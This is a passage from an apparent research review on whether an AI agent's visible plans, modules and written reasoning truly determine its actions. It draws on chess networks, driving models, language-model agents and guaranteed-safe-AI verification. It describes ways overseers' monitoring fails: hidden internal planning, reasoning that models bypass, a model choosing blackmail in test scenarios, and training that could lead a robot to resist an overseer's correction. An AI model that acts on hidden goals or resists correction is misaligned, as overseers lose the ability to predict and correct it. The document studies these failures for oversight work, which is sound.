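The study used unusually sharp puzzles, and the network may rely on simpler rules in quiet positions. The study also followed only one line of play at a time, so it showed look-ahead but not *search*, which means comparing several lines.

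#### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed the second limit with 609 puzzles in which the network's preference was split between two good first moves. Damaging the information on the square where one line's third move would land often made the network more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines by where they lead.

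Cruz also tested for moves further ahead and found that information about the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe could sometimes find the seventh move, though its accuracy was low. The part of the network that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when checkmate was near, and another part seemed to do similar work in other positions. An overseer who monitored only the first part would miss much of the look-ahead.

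Probes could find the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect on the chosen move. Cruz concludes that these methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may matter less to an overseer than it seems to, because in either case the network uses information about future moves that is missing from the search record.

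### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) showed that, in thousands of positions, you cannot tell the network's move by reading the look-ahead described in Jenner's and Cruz's work.

To find out what move the network would choose if it stopped computing early, the researchers switched off the contributions of all layers after a given point and let the output stage work with what remained. This gives a full set of move probabilities for each layer. Later layers generally play much better chess, but in many puzzles an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first and the final output ranked a different move first. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*.

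Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if, after the correct first move was played, the network gave more than 50% probability to each of its own remaining moves in the winning line. So the network could continue the winning line in these puzzles but didn't choose its first move. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

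#### The look-ahead still works

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects, so a failure of look-ahead does not seem to explain the forgetting. The third move's square was still unusually important, and the same single number still carried information back from it. Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, though probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten ones.

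The network's other output, an estimate of the chance of winning, supports the same conclusion. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network preferred.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last stage at which squares exchange information, and lost that rank only in the final processing step.

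#### A habit of safe play

The correct moves have something in common. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. This suggested that a general preference for safe chess was overruling the calculation. ("Safe" here means cautious play. It has nothing to do with AI safety.)

To test the idea, the researchers used ordinary games to find which change to the network's internal numbers would make it give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then shifted those numbers in the opposite direction just before the last layer. They chose the strength of the shift using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The same shift recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

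This is good causal evidence, but it leaves some doubt about what the push does. With the push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had got right before, so some of the benefit may come from making the network favour bold moves, which puzzles reward. The network also lost 129 puzzles it used to solve, while gaining 519. However, when Sandmann and colleagues applied a similar push near the start of the network, about three quarters of the improvement on the forgotten puzzles it recovered appeared only in the final layer, which fits an override better than improved calculation. They don't know how the network implements the preference, and they ran the causal tests on only one network, though other versions of Leela also have forgotten puzzles.

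This result is awkward for plan inspection because a circuit can influence a network's output without determining it. In the forgotten puzzles, an overseer could have located the look-ahead circuit, confirmed by intervention that it affects the output, and learned to read it, but would still have predicted a knight sacrifice when the network chose a quiet rook move. In the terms used earlier, the internal plan was legible, accurate and had some influence, but it was incomplete because a preference stored elsewhere in the network changed the outcome.

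#### What explicit search repairs

When Leela plays as a complete engine, the network's top-ranked move is only a starting point for the search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on how many positions it could examine. They also ran a version that took its prior from the next-to-last layer, before most of the forgetting occurs.

| Positions examined | Solved with the normal prior | Solved with the next-to-last layer's prior |
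|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The value in the first row is zero because, with one position, the engine plays the network's first choice. With enough search, the engine almost always finds the right move. So here the component labelled "planner" affects the engine's moves by correcting the network that guides it. But the correction takes computation, and with eight positions the engine still got nearly half of the puzzles wrong.

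The search's task was fairly easy because, in a typical forgotten puzzle, the network still assigned the solution a probability of about 16%, far above the 1% that kept the robot's service lift out of its search tree. A stronger override could keep the search from finding a good option for much longer.

Removing the last layer would be a poor remedy, because that layer improves play in most positions and harms it in a minority. In the researchers' tournament, the network without search was rated 2268 with all its layers and 1670 when the researchers read its moves one layer earlier.

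The training objective doesn't explain these failures either. Leela's network, like MuZero's, learns to match the visit counts of a search. When the researchers ran that training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received an average of 93.1% of the visits. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and the network applied a preference that had worked well in ordinary games. An overseer should expect a robot whose policy network learned good habits in quiet buildings to carry those habits into situations it never met in training.

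### Planning in language models

The evidence from language models is more scattered. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) credits Lindsey and colleagues with locating the first planning circuit in a pretrained language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 2025. When the model writes rhyming verse, it chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that leads up to it. The 2026 paper reproduced this finding in openly available models, and reports that a family of methods that could locate factual recall in these models failed to locate the planning. An auditor who tries one method and finds no planning therefore has only weak evidence that the model does not plan.

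*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In the planning circuits that worked, internal features represented the planned word and activated other features that helped the model lead up to it. Larger models planned more, but they didn't use one circuit for every task, and the study describes their abilities as piecemeal. Understanding how a model plans rhymes may therefore not help an overseer understand how it plans a purchase.

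*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that even when a probe could decode a model's upcoming output from its internal state, patching didn't always show that the model used that information. Evidence that it did appeared only at certain scales and in certain architectures.

Late overrides may not be limited to chess. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a language model's middle layers held the correct answer and later layers replaced it, either because the prompt contained false examples or because the model deferred to the user. If a model runs without an external search, nothing later corrects such an error.

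### What a capable policy must contain

These findings come from particular networks, but a theorem gives a more general reason to expect that parts of an agent not labelled "world model" hold knowledge of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct a model of its environment.

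The proof works by giving the agent choices between two goals. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a sticky fire door opens when the robot pushes it. The auditor offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can sound its horn and then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most *k* times, or it can flash its light and then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than *k* times. A competent robot begins with the signal for the more likely outcome, so the auditor needs to see only its first action. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, the robot will flash its light for every *k* up to 6 and sound its horn from 7 upwards. The auditor can infer from the switch at 7 out of 10 that the door opens about 70% of the time.

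The same procedure works for any transition in the environment. Richens and colleagues show that the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of successive subgoals in any goal the agent can handle. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent, so at δ = 0 it matches the best. If δ is 0.1 and P is 10%, the estimate is within 10 percentage points when n is 21, and within about 3 when n is 201.

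The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes it fully and can get from any state to any other. The agent must also choose its actions without randomness and reach the required standard on every goal the procedure uses. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although these agents failed completely at some goals, the procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error.

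Two exceptions matter for safety. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain such a model, and the guarantee is weak for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and n = 201, a 1% chance of collision comes with a possible error of about 1 percentage point, as large as the risk itself.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxed some of the assumptions. The result still holds, with a larger error, if the agent acts partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Agents that don't act at random only need to be good at much simpler choices, between two sequences of events. The result also extends to agents that can't see everything, but only if the goals refer to the true state of the world, which the agent may be unable to observe. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can do well without knowing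 the underlying world.

#### What the theorem means for a labelled world model

The theorem concerns the behaviour of a whole agent, so if the robot chooses every action by searching with its labelled world model, the knowledge that the auditor extracts may simply be that model's. To learn about the policy network, the auditor would have to switch off the search and test the network alone. If the network still achieved a wide range of long goals, the theorem would imply that it contains separate knowledge of the building. Correcting an error in the labelled world model wouldn't then correct the same error in the network.

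Existing game-playing agents don't meet this condition, because each pursues only one goal. Leela's network, for example, was trained only to win at chess. The theorem becomes more relevant as agents take on more varied tasks.

Richens and colleagues also state explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a model, without showing that the agent uses it to plan. The information might sit in a component that simulates the future, or it might be spread across thousands of learned responses. The procedure recovers how the environment actually behaves, to within the error bound. To learn what a mistaken robot expects, an auditor must also assume that the robot acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs.

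### Internal planning and internal goals

An unlabelled planner would be more worrying if it had a different goal from the explicit planner. Suppose the robot's search aims at fast, safe deliveries, but its policy network has learned to plan routes that save battery. The network could give a low prior to every route that uses more power. As with the service lift, the search record wouldn't show why.

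No study described here has found this. The nearest case is DRC, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They argue that the values in DRC's path channels act as an internal measure of how good a move is, and that this differs from the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels don't account for a route's length. DRC usually prefers short routes because a short trail joins up sooner than a long one. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths. They regard the difference as benign, and it is very different from a rival goal, but it shows that an internal planner can get the right results for a reason its designers didn't specify.

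In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead and the network's own estimate of winning both favoured the solution, but a habit that usually helps to win games overrode them. All three came from training to play good chess, so the evidence fits this description better than a conflict between goals.

The experiments would probably have missed any rival goal, because in each case the researchers knew what a good plan would contain and checked whether the network contained it. Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that the network got wrong, because it might have been looking ahead along some other line, which would be hard to demonstrate without knowing the line. Sandmann and colleagues did study failures, but they too looked for the known solution. Bush and colleagues chose questions about boxes and squares because those are the natural ones for Sokoban. An overseer worried about an unexpected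 goal would not know what to look for. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests starting from a broad piece of behaviour, such as a refusal or a recommendation, and tracing its causes back through the network, but its own experiments covered only simple tasks.

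## Modules that absorb or bypass one another's work

A robot with a separate module for each task may not divide the work as its design diagram shows. Suppose one module is meant to list the people in a corridor, and a second is meant to decide which of them are in the way. Training rewards only good trips, so the first module might learn to list just the people who are in the way, leaving the second with nothing to do. This is *absorption*, in which one module does another's task. The robot still drives well, but an overseer may read "nobody in the north corridor" when three people are standing against the wall there.

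In *bypass*, information reaches the action without passing through the labelled module, as when the reactive policy drove the robot's wheels while a separate planner wrote reports. The module's output may still mean what its label suggests, but mediation fails because the action doesn't depend on it. Absorption, by contrast, changes what a module's output means, whether or not that output controls the action. A bypass can also cause absorption, since a module with direct access to the camera images can take over the work of the modules before it.

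### A counting module that takes over

The clearest measurements of absorption come from *neural module networks*, an older design for answering questions about images and text. Such a network turns a sentence into a short program that reads like an explanation of the answer, and runs each step with its own trained module. For "all the dogs are black", a "find" module should locate the dogs, a "filter" module should pick out the black ones, a "count" module should count both groups, and a final step should compare the totals.

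Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether the modules did what their names suggest. Their network judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. An object detector drew boxes around things in them, and modules such as "find" gave each box a probability of being the right one. The researchers supplied the correct program for every sentence, so a bad program couldn't cause mistakes. In the basic version, they trained the network only on its final answers. Experts then marked the boxes that each module should have chosen in 536 examples.

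*Module-wise faithfulness* is how closely each module's output matches the operation its label names. The researchers scored it with F1, which is high only if a module picks most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. A perfect F1 is 1, but the highest possible score here was 0.89 because the detector's boxes didn't always fit the objects.

The results depended heavily on what the count module could do. The most expressive version received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities. The simplest only added up the probabilities, so the total could be right only if "find" and "filter" had worked correctly. A third version also did not use the visual features, but it had a few hundred adjustable numbers that let it learn to discount overlapping boxes.

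| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module that also discounts overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" pretrained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with pretraining and isolated words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate of these networks was also the least faithful, so someone who compared them by their answers alone would have chosen it. In one example, its "find" module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but its "count" module still returned the correct number, three.

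The "isolated words" in the last row address another cause of absorption. A modern language network represents each word together with its context, so its representation of "car" in "red car" may include the redness. A module that should find every car can then learn to find only the red ones, which makes "filter" redundant. The researchers prevented this by removing all the words a module wasn't supposed to use. Before that, "find" failed to select any llamas in one picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), a review of such systems, gives the similar example of a module for "left of" that also learns to check for red. It also mentions a network in which one module preprocessed the image instead of performing its labelled task.

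Even with every remedy, faithfulness reached only about half of the possible 0.89, at a cost of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy.

#### Supervising the modules

Subramanian and colleagues also studied a network that answered questions about written passages, and measured its faithfulness with an error score (lower is better). Training some modules on the numbers and dates they should pick out, as well as on the final answers, cut the error from 11.2 to 6.5. Modules without their own training labels improved too, with the error for the "find" module falling from 13.7 to 7.6. The answers also improved slightly.

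One version of the text network had a module that could bypass the intermediate steps and answer directly from the passage. Adding it raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but also raised the faithfulness error from 6.9 to 9.5. Whenever the network used this module on a training question, the interpretable modules learned nothing from that question. A bypass can therefore make the interpretable modules worse, as well as reducing their influence on the answer.

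The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new problems. The researchers tested the photograph networks on longer programs than they had trained on, and on new combinations of steps. The faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. They trained the text network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. A developer who selects designs by test performance might therefore favour faithful modules on one task and unfaithful ones on another.

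These networks were small, and they answered questions rather than planning. But absorption could also happen in MuZero, because its networks are trained jointly and its prediction network is expressive enough to do work meant for the dynamics network. It would be surprising if absorption happened only in question-answering networks.

### Concepts that carry extra information

Later research on absorption has concentrated on *concept bottleneck models*, which are supposed to make bypass impossible. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines such a model as two functions in sequence:

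ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The encoder g turns an input x, such as an image, into a list ĉ of values for concepts that people have named. The classifier f predicts the answer ŷ from that list alone, so the concepts appear to explain the whole decision.

However, a concept's value can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the robot's bottleneck includes the concept "wet floor", and wet floors have no bearing on which way it should turn. On a wet floor, the encoder outputs 0.90 before a north turn and 0.95 before a south turn. On a dry floor, it outputs 0.05 before a north turn and 0.10 before a south turn. An auditor who rounds these numbers to 0 or 1 will find the concept always correct. But the encoder has already worked out the turn, which was the classifier's job, and the classifier can read it from the exact value.

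*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines *task leakage* as the case where a concept's predicted value, Ĉ, carries more information about the answer, Y, than its true value, C, does: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). If the robot turns north and south equally often, the true state of the floor carries 0 bits of information about the turn and the encoder's output carries 1 bit.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that encoded a basketball team's name in the concept "young", which helped it reach the answer "male". Leakage like this doesn't make the answers worse, so performance tests are unlikely to reveal it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, rounding every concept to yes or no, which would remove the signal in the robot's "wet floor"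 value. However, some models also give the classifier a direct connection to the image, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that removing this connection can substantially reduce performance.

A test for leakage can miss a model that bypasses its concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of leakage and tested it mainly on synthetic data. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two other leakage measures to four designs, with one training run of each. On the measure of how much extra information the concepts carried about the answer, three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image and almost completely bypasses its concepts, yet on this score alone it would look the most trustworthy.

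### Driving models that write their reasoning first

Some self-driving systems use a language model that also processes images. The model writes a few sentences about the scene, such as "a pedestrian is crossing, so slow down", and then outputs a trajectory, a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. The text looks like a plan that an overseer could inspect.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether the trajectory depends on the text. They built a training set of about 50,000 samples from recordings of human driving in 61 types of situation. Each sample stored the camera images, the vehicle data, the written reasoning and the human driver's trajectory separately. The vehicle data consisted of the car's current motion, recent history and navigation instructions, all supplied as text. The researchers could then leave out one kind of information,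 train a new agent on the rest and see how much worse it drove.

The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second trajectories. The *open-loop* score compares the agent's trajectory with the human driver's, and the *closed-loop* score comes from a simulation in which the agent's trajectory moves the car.

| What the agent had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, vehicle data and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
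| No written reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No written reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Everything except recent history | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Everything except recent history and current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Everything except the vehicle data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning made no difference to these scores, and an agent that couldn't see the road drove as well as one that could. Performance collapsed without the vehicle data. The only possible sign that reasoning helped was the collision rate, which was 2.15% with reasoning and 2.55% without it. But the rate for the agent that couldn't see the road was 2.45%, so the difference may mean little.

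One reason is that a car's motion over the next three seconds usually resembles its motion over the last few. Song and colleagues accept that this reflects a weakness in the benchmark as well as in the agents. The way they produced the reasoning may also have weakened its link to the trajectory. They showed GPT-4.1 the human driver's future trajectory and had it write the reasoning, so the agents learned from explanations of a decision the driver had already made.

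These comparisons between separately trained agents show that an agent can drive well without writing its reasoning, but they don't show whether an agent that does write it uses it. To test this, the researchers took the agent trained on everything and replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. It scored 92.39 and 92.17, almost the same as before. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate trajectories and a format that included reasoning, didn't improve the scores.

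#### Perturbing the vehicle data

Song and colleagues also devised a test that needs no retraining. They added a small sideways component to the car's reported velocity and left the images unchanged. An agent that relied on the scene should largely ignore the error. They measured how far the end of the trajectory moved, and divided this by the distance the car would have drifted if the false velocity were real:

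shift in endpoint ÷ (δ × v × T)

Here v is the car's speed, T is the trajectory's duration in seconds and δ is the size of the false component as a fraction of the speed. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, an error of δ = 0.1 over three seconds gives a drift of 0.1 × 10 × 3 = 3 metres. A ratio of 0 would mean the agent ignored the false reading, and a ratio of 1 would mean a shift as large as the drift.

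Across 300 situations, the average ratio was 1.00 at δ = 0.02 and 2.17 at δ = 0.1, where the endpoint moved by 5.89 metres on average. The agent therefore overreacted to a small error that the cameras contradicted. GPT-4o, a much larger model not specially trained for driving, had a ratio of 1.35 at δ = 0.1.

A high ratio is evidence that the agent relies on the vehicle data, but doesn't prove that it ignores its reasoning, because any sensible driver considers the car's velocity. The researchers' other test better distinguishes relying on the data from ignoring the reasoning. They mirrored the car's recent path so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the agent then planned a turn in the opposite direction, while its written reasoning still correctly supported the original turn. An overseer who relied on that reasoning would have expected the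 opposite turn from the one the agent planned.

#### Changing what the reasoning recommends

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how far the trajectory moves when the reasoning changes. In four existing driving models, they altered the decision in the model's own text by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a template, or substituting a decision from another scene. They also tested deleting the text. Because any change of wording might slightly affect a model, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras to give a sense of its size.

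The table covers the three models tested on a shared set of recorded drives. The last column counts the trips on which the model's unedited text named left or right and the trajectory ended on that side.

| Model | Effect of altering the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Direction matched the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 1% to 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 2% to 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
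| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14% to 19% | Under 1% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's trajectory usually matched its text, but it depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text recommended. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to the content of its text, yet its cars went in the stated direction less than half the time. An overseer who checked only for agreement would trust AutoVLA's reasoning most, although the intervention gives weaker evidence that the content of AutoVLA's text controls the car. The endpoint is a crude measure of small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges left around a truck may have returned to its lane by the end. But Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories ended only 0.01 metres apart at the median, so the text was almost useless for predicting where the car would finish.

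The two Alpamayo models share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 was further trained with reinforcement learning. This may be why it responds more consistently to its text, though Song and colleagues found no such benefit from the reinforcement learning they tried. The fourth model, ORION, behaved much like AutoVLA on a different set of drives. The researchers excluded another system, OmniDrive, because its planning component never receives the written reasoning.

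In a separate test, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove an object that a model had cited in its reasoning, such as a parked truck. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the new trajectory didn't always follow the manoeuvre described in that reasoning. The reasoning can therefore describe the scene accurately and still be a poor guide to what the car will do.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) also found that reasoning had little influence. Driving models produced nearly identical trajectories when contradictory instructions, such as emergency braking and aggressive acceleration, were inserted into their reasoning, as long as the models had images or vehicle history.

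#### When the reasoning does steer

Robots that write out their reasoning before they act do not always bypass it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) corrupted a robot policy's reasoning in seven ways, and the most damaging was swapping the name of the object the robot should handle. The instruction still named the right object, so the policy must have relied at least partly on its reasoning.

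Experiments that edit written reasoning may also underestimate its influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a language model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or copied from elsewhere had small effects on these choices. Replacing a sentence with one that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. This is probably because the model treats foreign text as a mistake and corrects it. The edits in the driving studies also came mostly from outside the model, so the same tendency could partly explain the weak response to them.

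### Plans and execution in language-model agents

Language-model agents often abandon the plans they write, as described earlier, but this doesn't show whether a plan influences an agent whose actions match it.

One way to find out is to give the agent a plan that conflicts with its habits, as Liu and colleagues did with their coding agents. When they left out the step of reproducing the bug with a test, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote such a test anyway. When they moved that step to after the patch, Devstral-small still did it first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching, as the reordered plan required, but it usually did that when given no plan, too. Still, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, and DeepSeek-R1, which had complied with it least, had the largest drop. A plan can evidently help an agent even when an overseer can't use it to predict the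 agent's steps.

#### Removing a plan and reversing it

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, provide the clearest case of agents following plans. They tested agents on 160 tasks, mostly in customer service, at points where the agent needed two pieces of information and could look them up in either order. They gave the agent either no plan or one of two plans that differed only in which item came first.

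In the retail tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna looked up item A first 90.9% of the time with the "A first" plan, 0.3% with the "B first" plan, and 84.9% with no plan. Reversing the "A first" plan therefore changed its behaviour by 91 percentage points, while removing it changed its behaviour by only 6. Across two models and three sets of tasks, reversing the plan changed behaviour by 67 to 99 points, and removing the "A first" plan changed it by 6 to 24.

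Removal had little effect because the agent would usually have chosen A anyway. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers reversed the order of the customer's records on the list. Luna's default switched to B, and the effect of removing the "A first" plan rose from 3 points to 100, though the plan was the same and Luna followed it equally well in both cases.

In Alpamayo-1.5, too, deleting the reasoning barely changed the trajectory, while altering the decision changed it noticeably. Song and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without reasoning also has this weakness, so their swapped decisions are stronger evidence of a bypass.

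The tasks in *The Default Trap* were nearly ideal for getting agents to follow a plan, because the plan concerned one early choice, both options were acceptable, and a single sentence stating the priority was usually enough to control the choice. Following the plan also had no clear effect on whether the customer-service agents completed their tasks. An agent that follows a one-step priority almost perfectly could still abandon a longer plan, such as one with ten steps.

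#### Following a wrong plan

In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model had to choose between two actions in a simulated household, and the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the worse one. The original model followed this argument 81.75% of the time, so its written reasoning clearly influenced its choice. After training intended to improve its judgement, it followed the argument only 28.25% of the time. The trained model still used its own reasoning, as its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% without it.

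A robot trained to resist bad reasoning is safer if someone tampers with its plan, but it may also resist an overseer's correction. If the overseer changes "north" to "south" in the plan and the robot's own assessment favours north, the training could lead it to go north anyway.

The failure can also happen at the last step. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) found that when agents operating mobile phones took a wrong action, their reasoning had often pointed to the correct one. Some models seemed to depend on shortcuts from their training and ignored or contradicted their reasoning. Stronger training could improve the actions but make this disconnect worse.

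#### Decisions that form before the text states them

A plan can influence an agent's action and still come too late to warn anyone. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model, as it moved through a maze described in text. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning text explicitly committed to a move, the forced choice had almost always stopped changing before then, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

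But when the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the forced choice followed the transplanted text, so the reasoning did affect the choice. The earlier text probably helps form the preference, which the model states only later. An overseer who waits for a sentence such as "I will go left" would learn of the choice well after the model had made it. If a model solved a problem without writing any reasoning, the overseer would have no text to check.

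In three other examples, Okcu and colleagues asked the model separately whether the way was blocked. It correctly answered that there was a wall, but it had not used that information when it chose to walk into the wall. An auditor who tested the model only with questions about the maze's layout would have found no fault.

#### How long a plan's influence lasts

Mehta and Datta (2026, *Plans Fade Fast*) looked for a plan's influence inside the network. They replayed the same household task with and without the messages containing the agent's plan, and compared the network's internal states just before each action. With Llama-3.1-70B, the average difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means the states point in the same direction. With Qwen3, a reasoning model, the difference grew over time.

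The drop is weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears, because the agent's later messages repeat parts of the plan, and so the version without the plan gradually comes to include some of it. The two versions also differ in length, which could affect the internal states regardless of what the plan contained.

Mehta and Datta then tested what happens when an agent discards old messages to save space, as agents on long tasks often must. Success fell from 56.7% with the full history to 22.0% with only the most recent messages. It was 20.7% when the agent also kept its plan, so keeping the plan didn't help. The agent seems to have needed its earlier observations and actions more than its plan, and an overseer who has only the plan wouldn't see them.

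#### Plans that software enforces

Oota and colleagues used several controllers to enforce plans. The one best suited to advance approval writes a complete plan at the start and never revises it. It raised success on the household tasks from 15% to 52% with Gemma-4, but only from 48% to 56% with DeepSeek-V4 and from 54% to 55% with Qwen3.6.

Enforcing the order of the steps also doesn't ensure that they all happen. This controller completed the whole plan within the allowed number of actions in only 54% to 73% of tasks. If an approved plan ended with a check that the stove was off, an overseer couldn't assume that the agent had reached that step.

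## Guaranteed safe AI and which of its guarantees depend on the agent's internals

An overseer who can't rely on an agent's plan can instead try to prove that its actions meet a safety specification. *Guaranteed safe AI*, the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues introduced earlier, does this with the specification, a verifier and a verification model.

### What counts as a guarantee

The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The definition also requires the specification to express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. Where feasible, the verification model should be conservative, allowing for more possible effects rather than fewer.

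Without a verification model, a verifier could only prove facts about inputs and outputs, such as "the wheels stop whenever the front sensor detects contact". The manager of the delivery robot's building wants to rule out a person getting hurt, so the verifier also needs a model of what each movement would cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version:

- The policy π takes everything the agent has observed and done so far, and returns a probability for each possible next action.
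- The verification model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns one or more probability distributions over what happens next.
- The specification ψ(π, m) assigns a number from 0 to 1 to the policy and the model together.
- The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

For the robot, ψ might be the probability of completing a trip without bumping into anyone, with a permitted range from 0.99 to 1.

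This definition treats the policy as a function from histories to actions, and includes neither a planner nor the agent's own world model. Two robots that would choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation get the same score, even if one plans and the other only reacts. The general scheme therefore doesn't require the agent to have an honest internal planner, so the core AI can remain uninterpretable.

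The opposite strategy would be to extract a readable policy from the network and prove properties of that policy directly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable world model may be easier to obtain, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

#### Levels of model and verifier

They rank verification models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

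| Level | Source of the verification model |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data and software |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't read |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
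| 5 | No model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The manager's floor plan and hourly counts would reach level 3 once experts had turned them into a causal model and audited it. A simulator trained on security-camera footage would be at level 1. One system can mix levels, with strict models for its sensors and looser ones for people. The model can list everything a pedestrian might do instead of predicting what the pedestrian will do, and the verifier then has to show that the robot is safe in each case. This keeps the model readable, but if the list includes "steps in front of the wheels", the robot may have to stay out of every occupied corridor.

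A second scale ranks verifiers:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which become more standardized and varied at each level |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for failures, at level 5 using the network's internal states as well |
| 6–7 | Uses methods that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 8 | Also calculates how much remains uncovered after a limited time |
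| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues require at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. The level matters a lot if a network plans in ways nobody knows about. If such planning makes the robot hit someone on one trip in 10,000, a thousand random test trips would include no collisions of this kind about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). A sound upper bound has to account for these collisions if the verification model covers the situations in which they happen.

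### Guarantees about what the agent does

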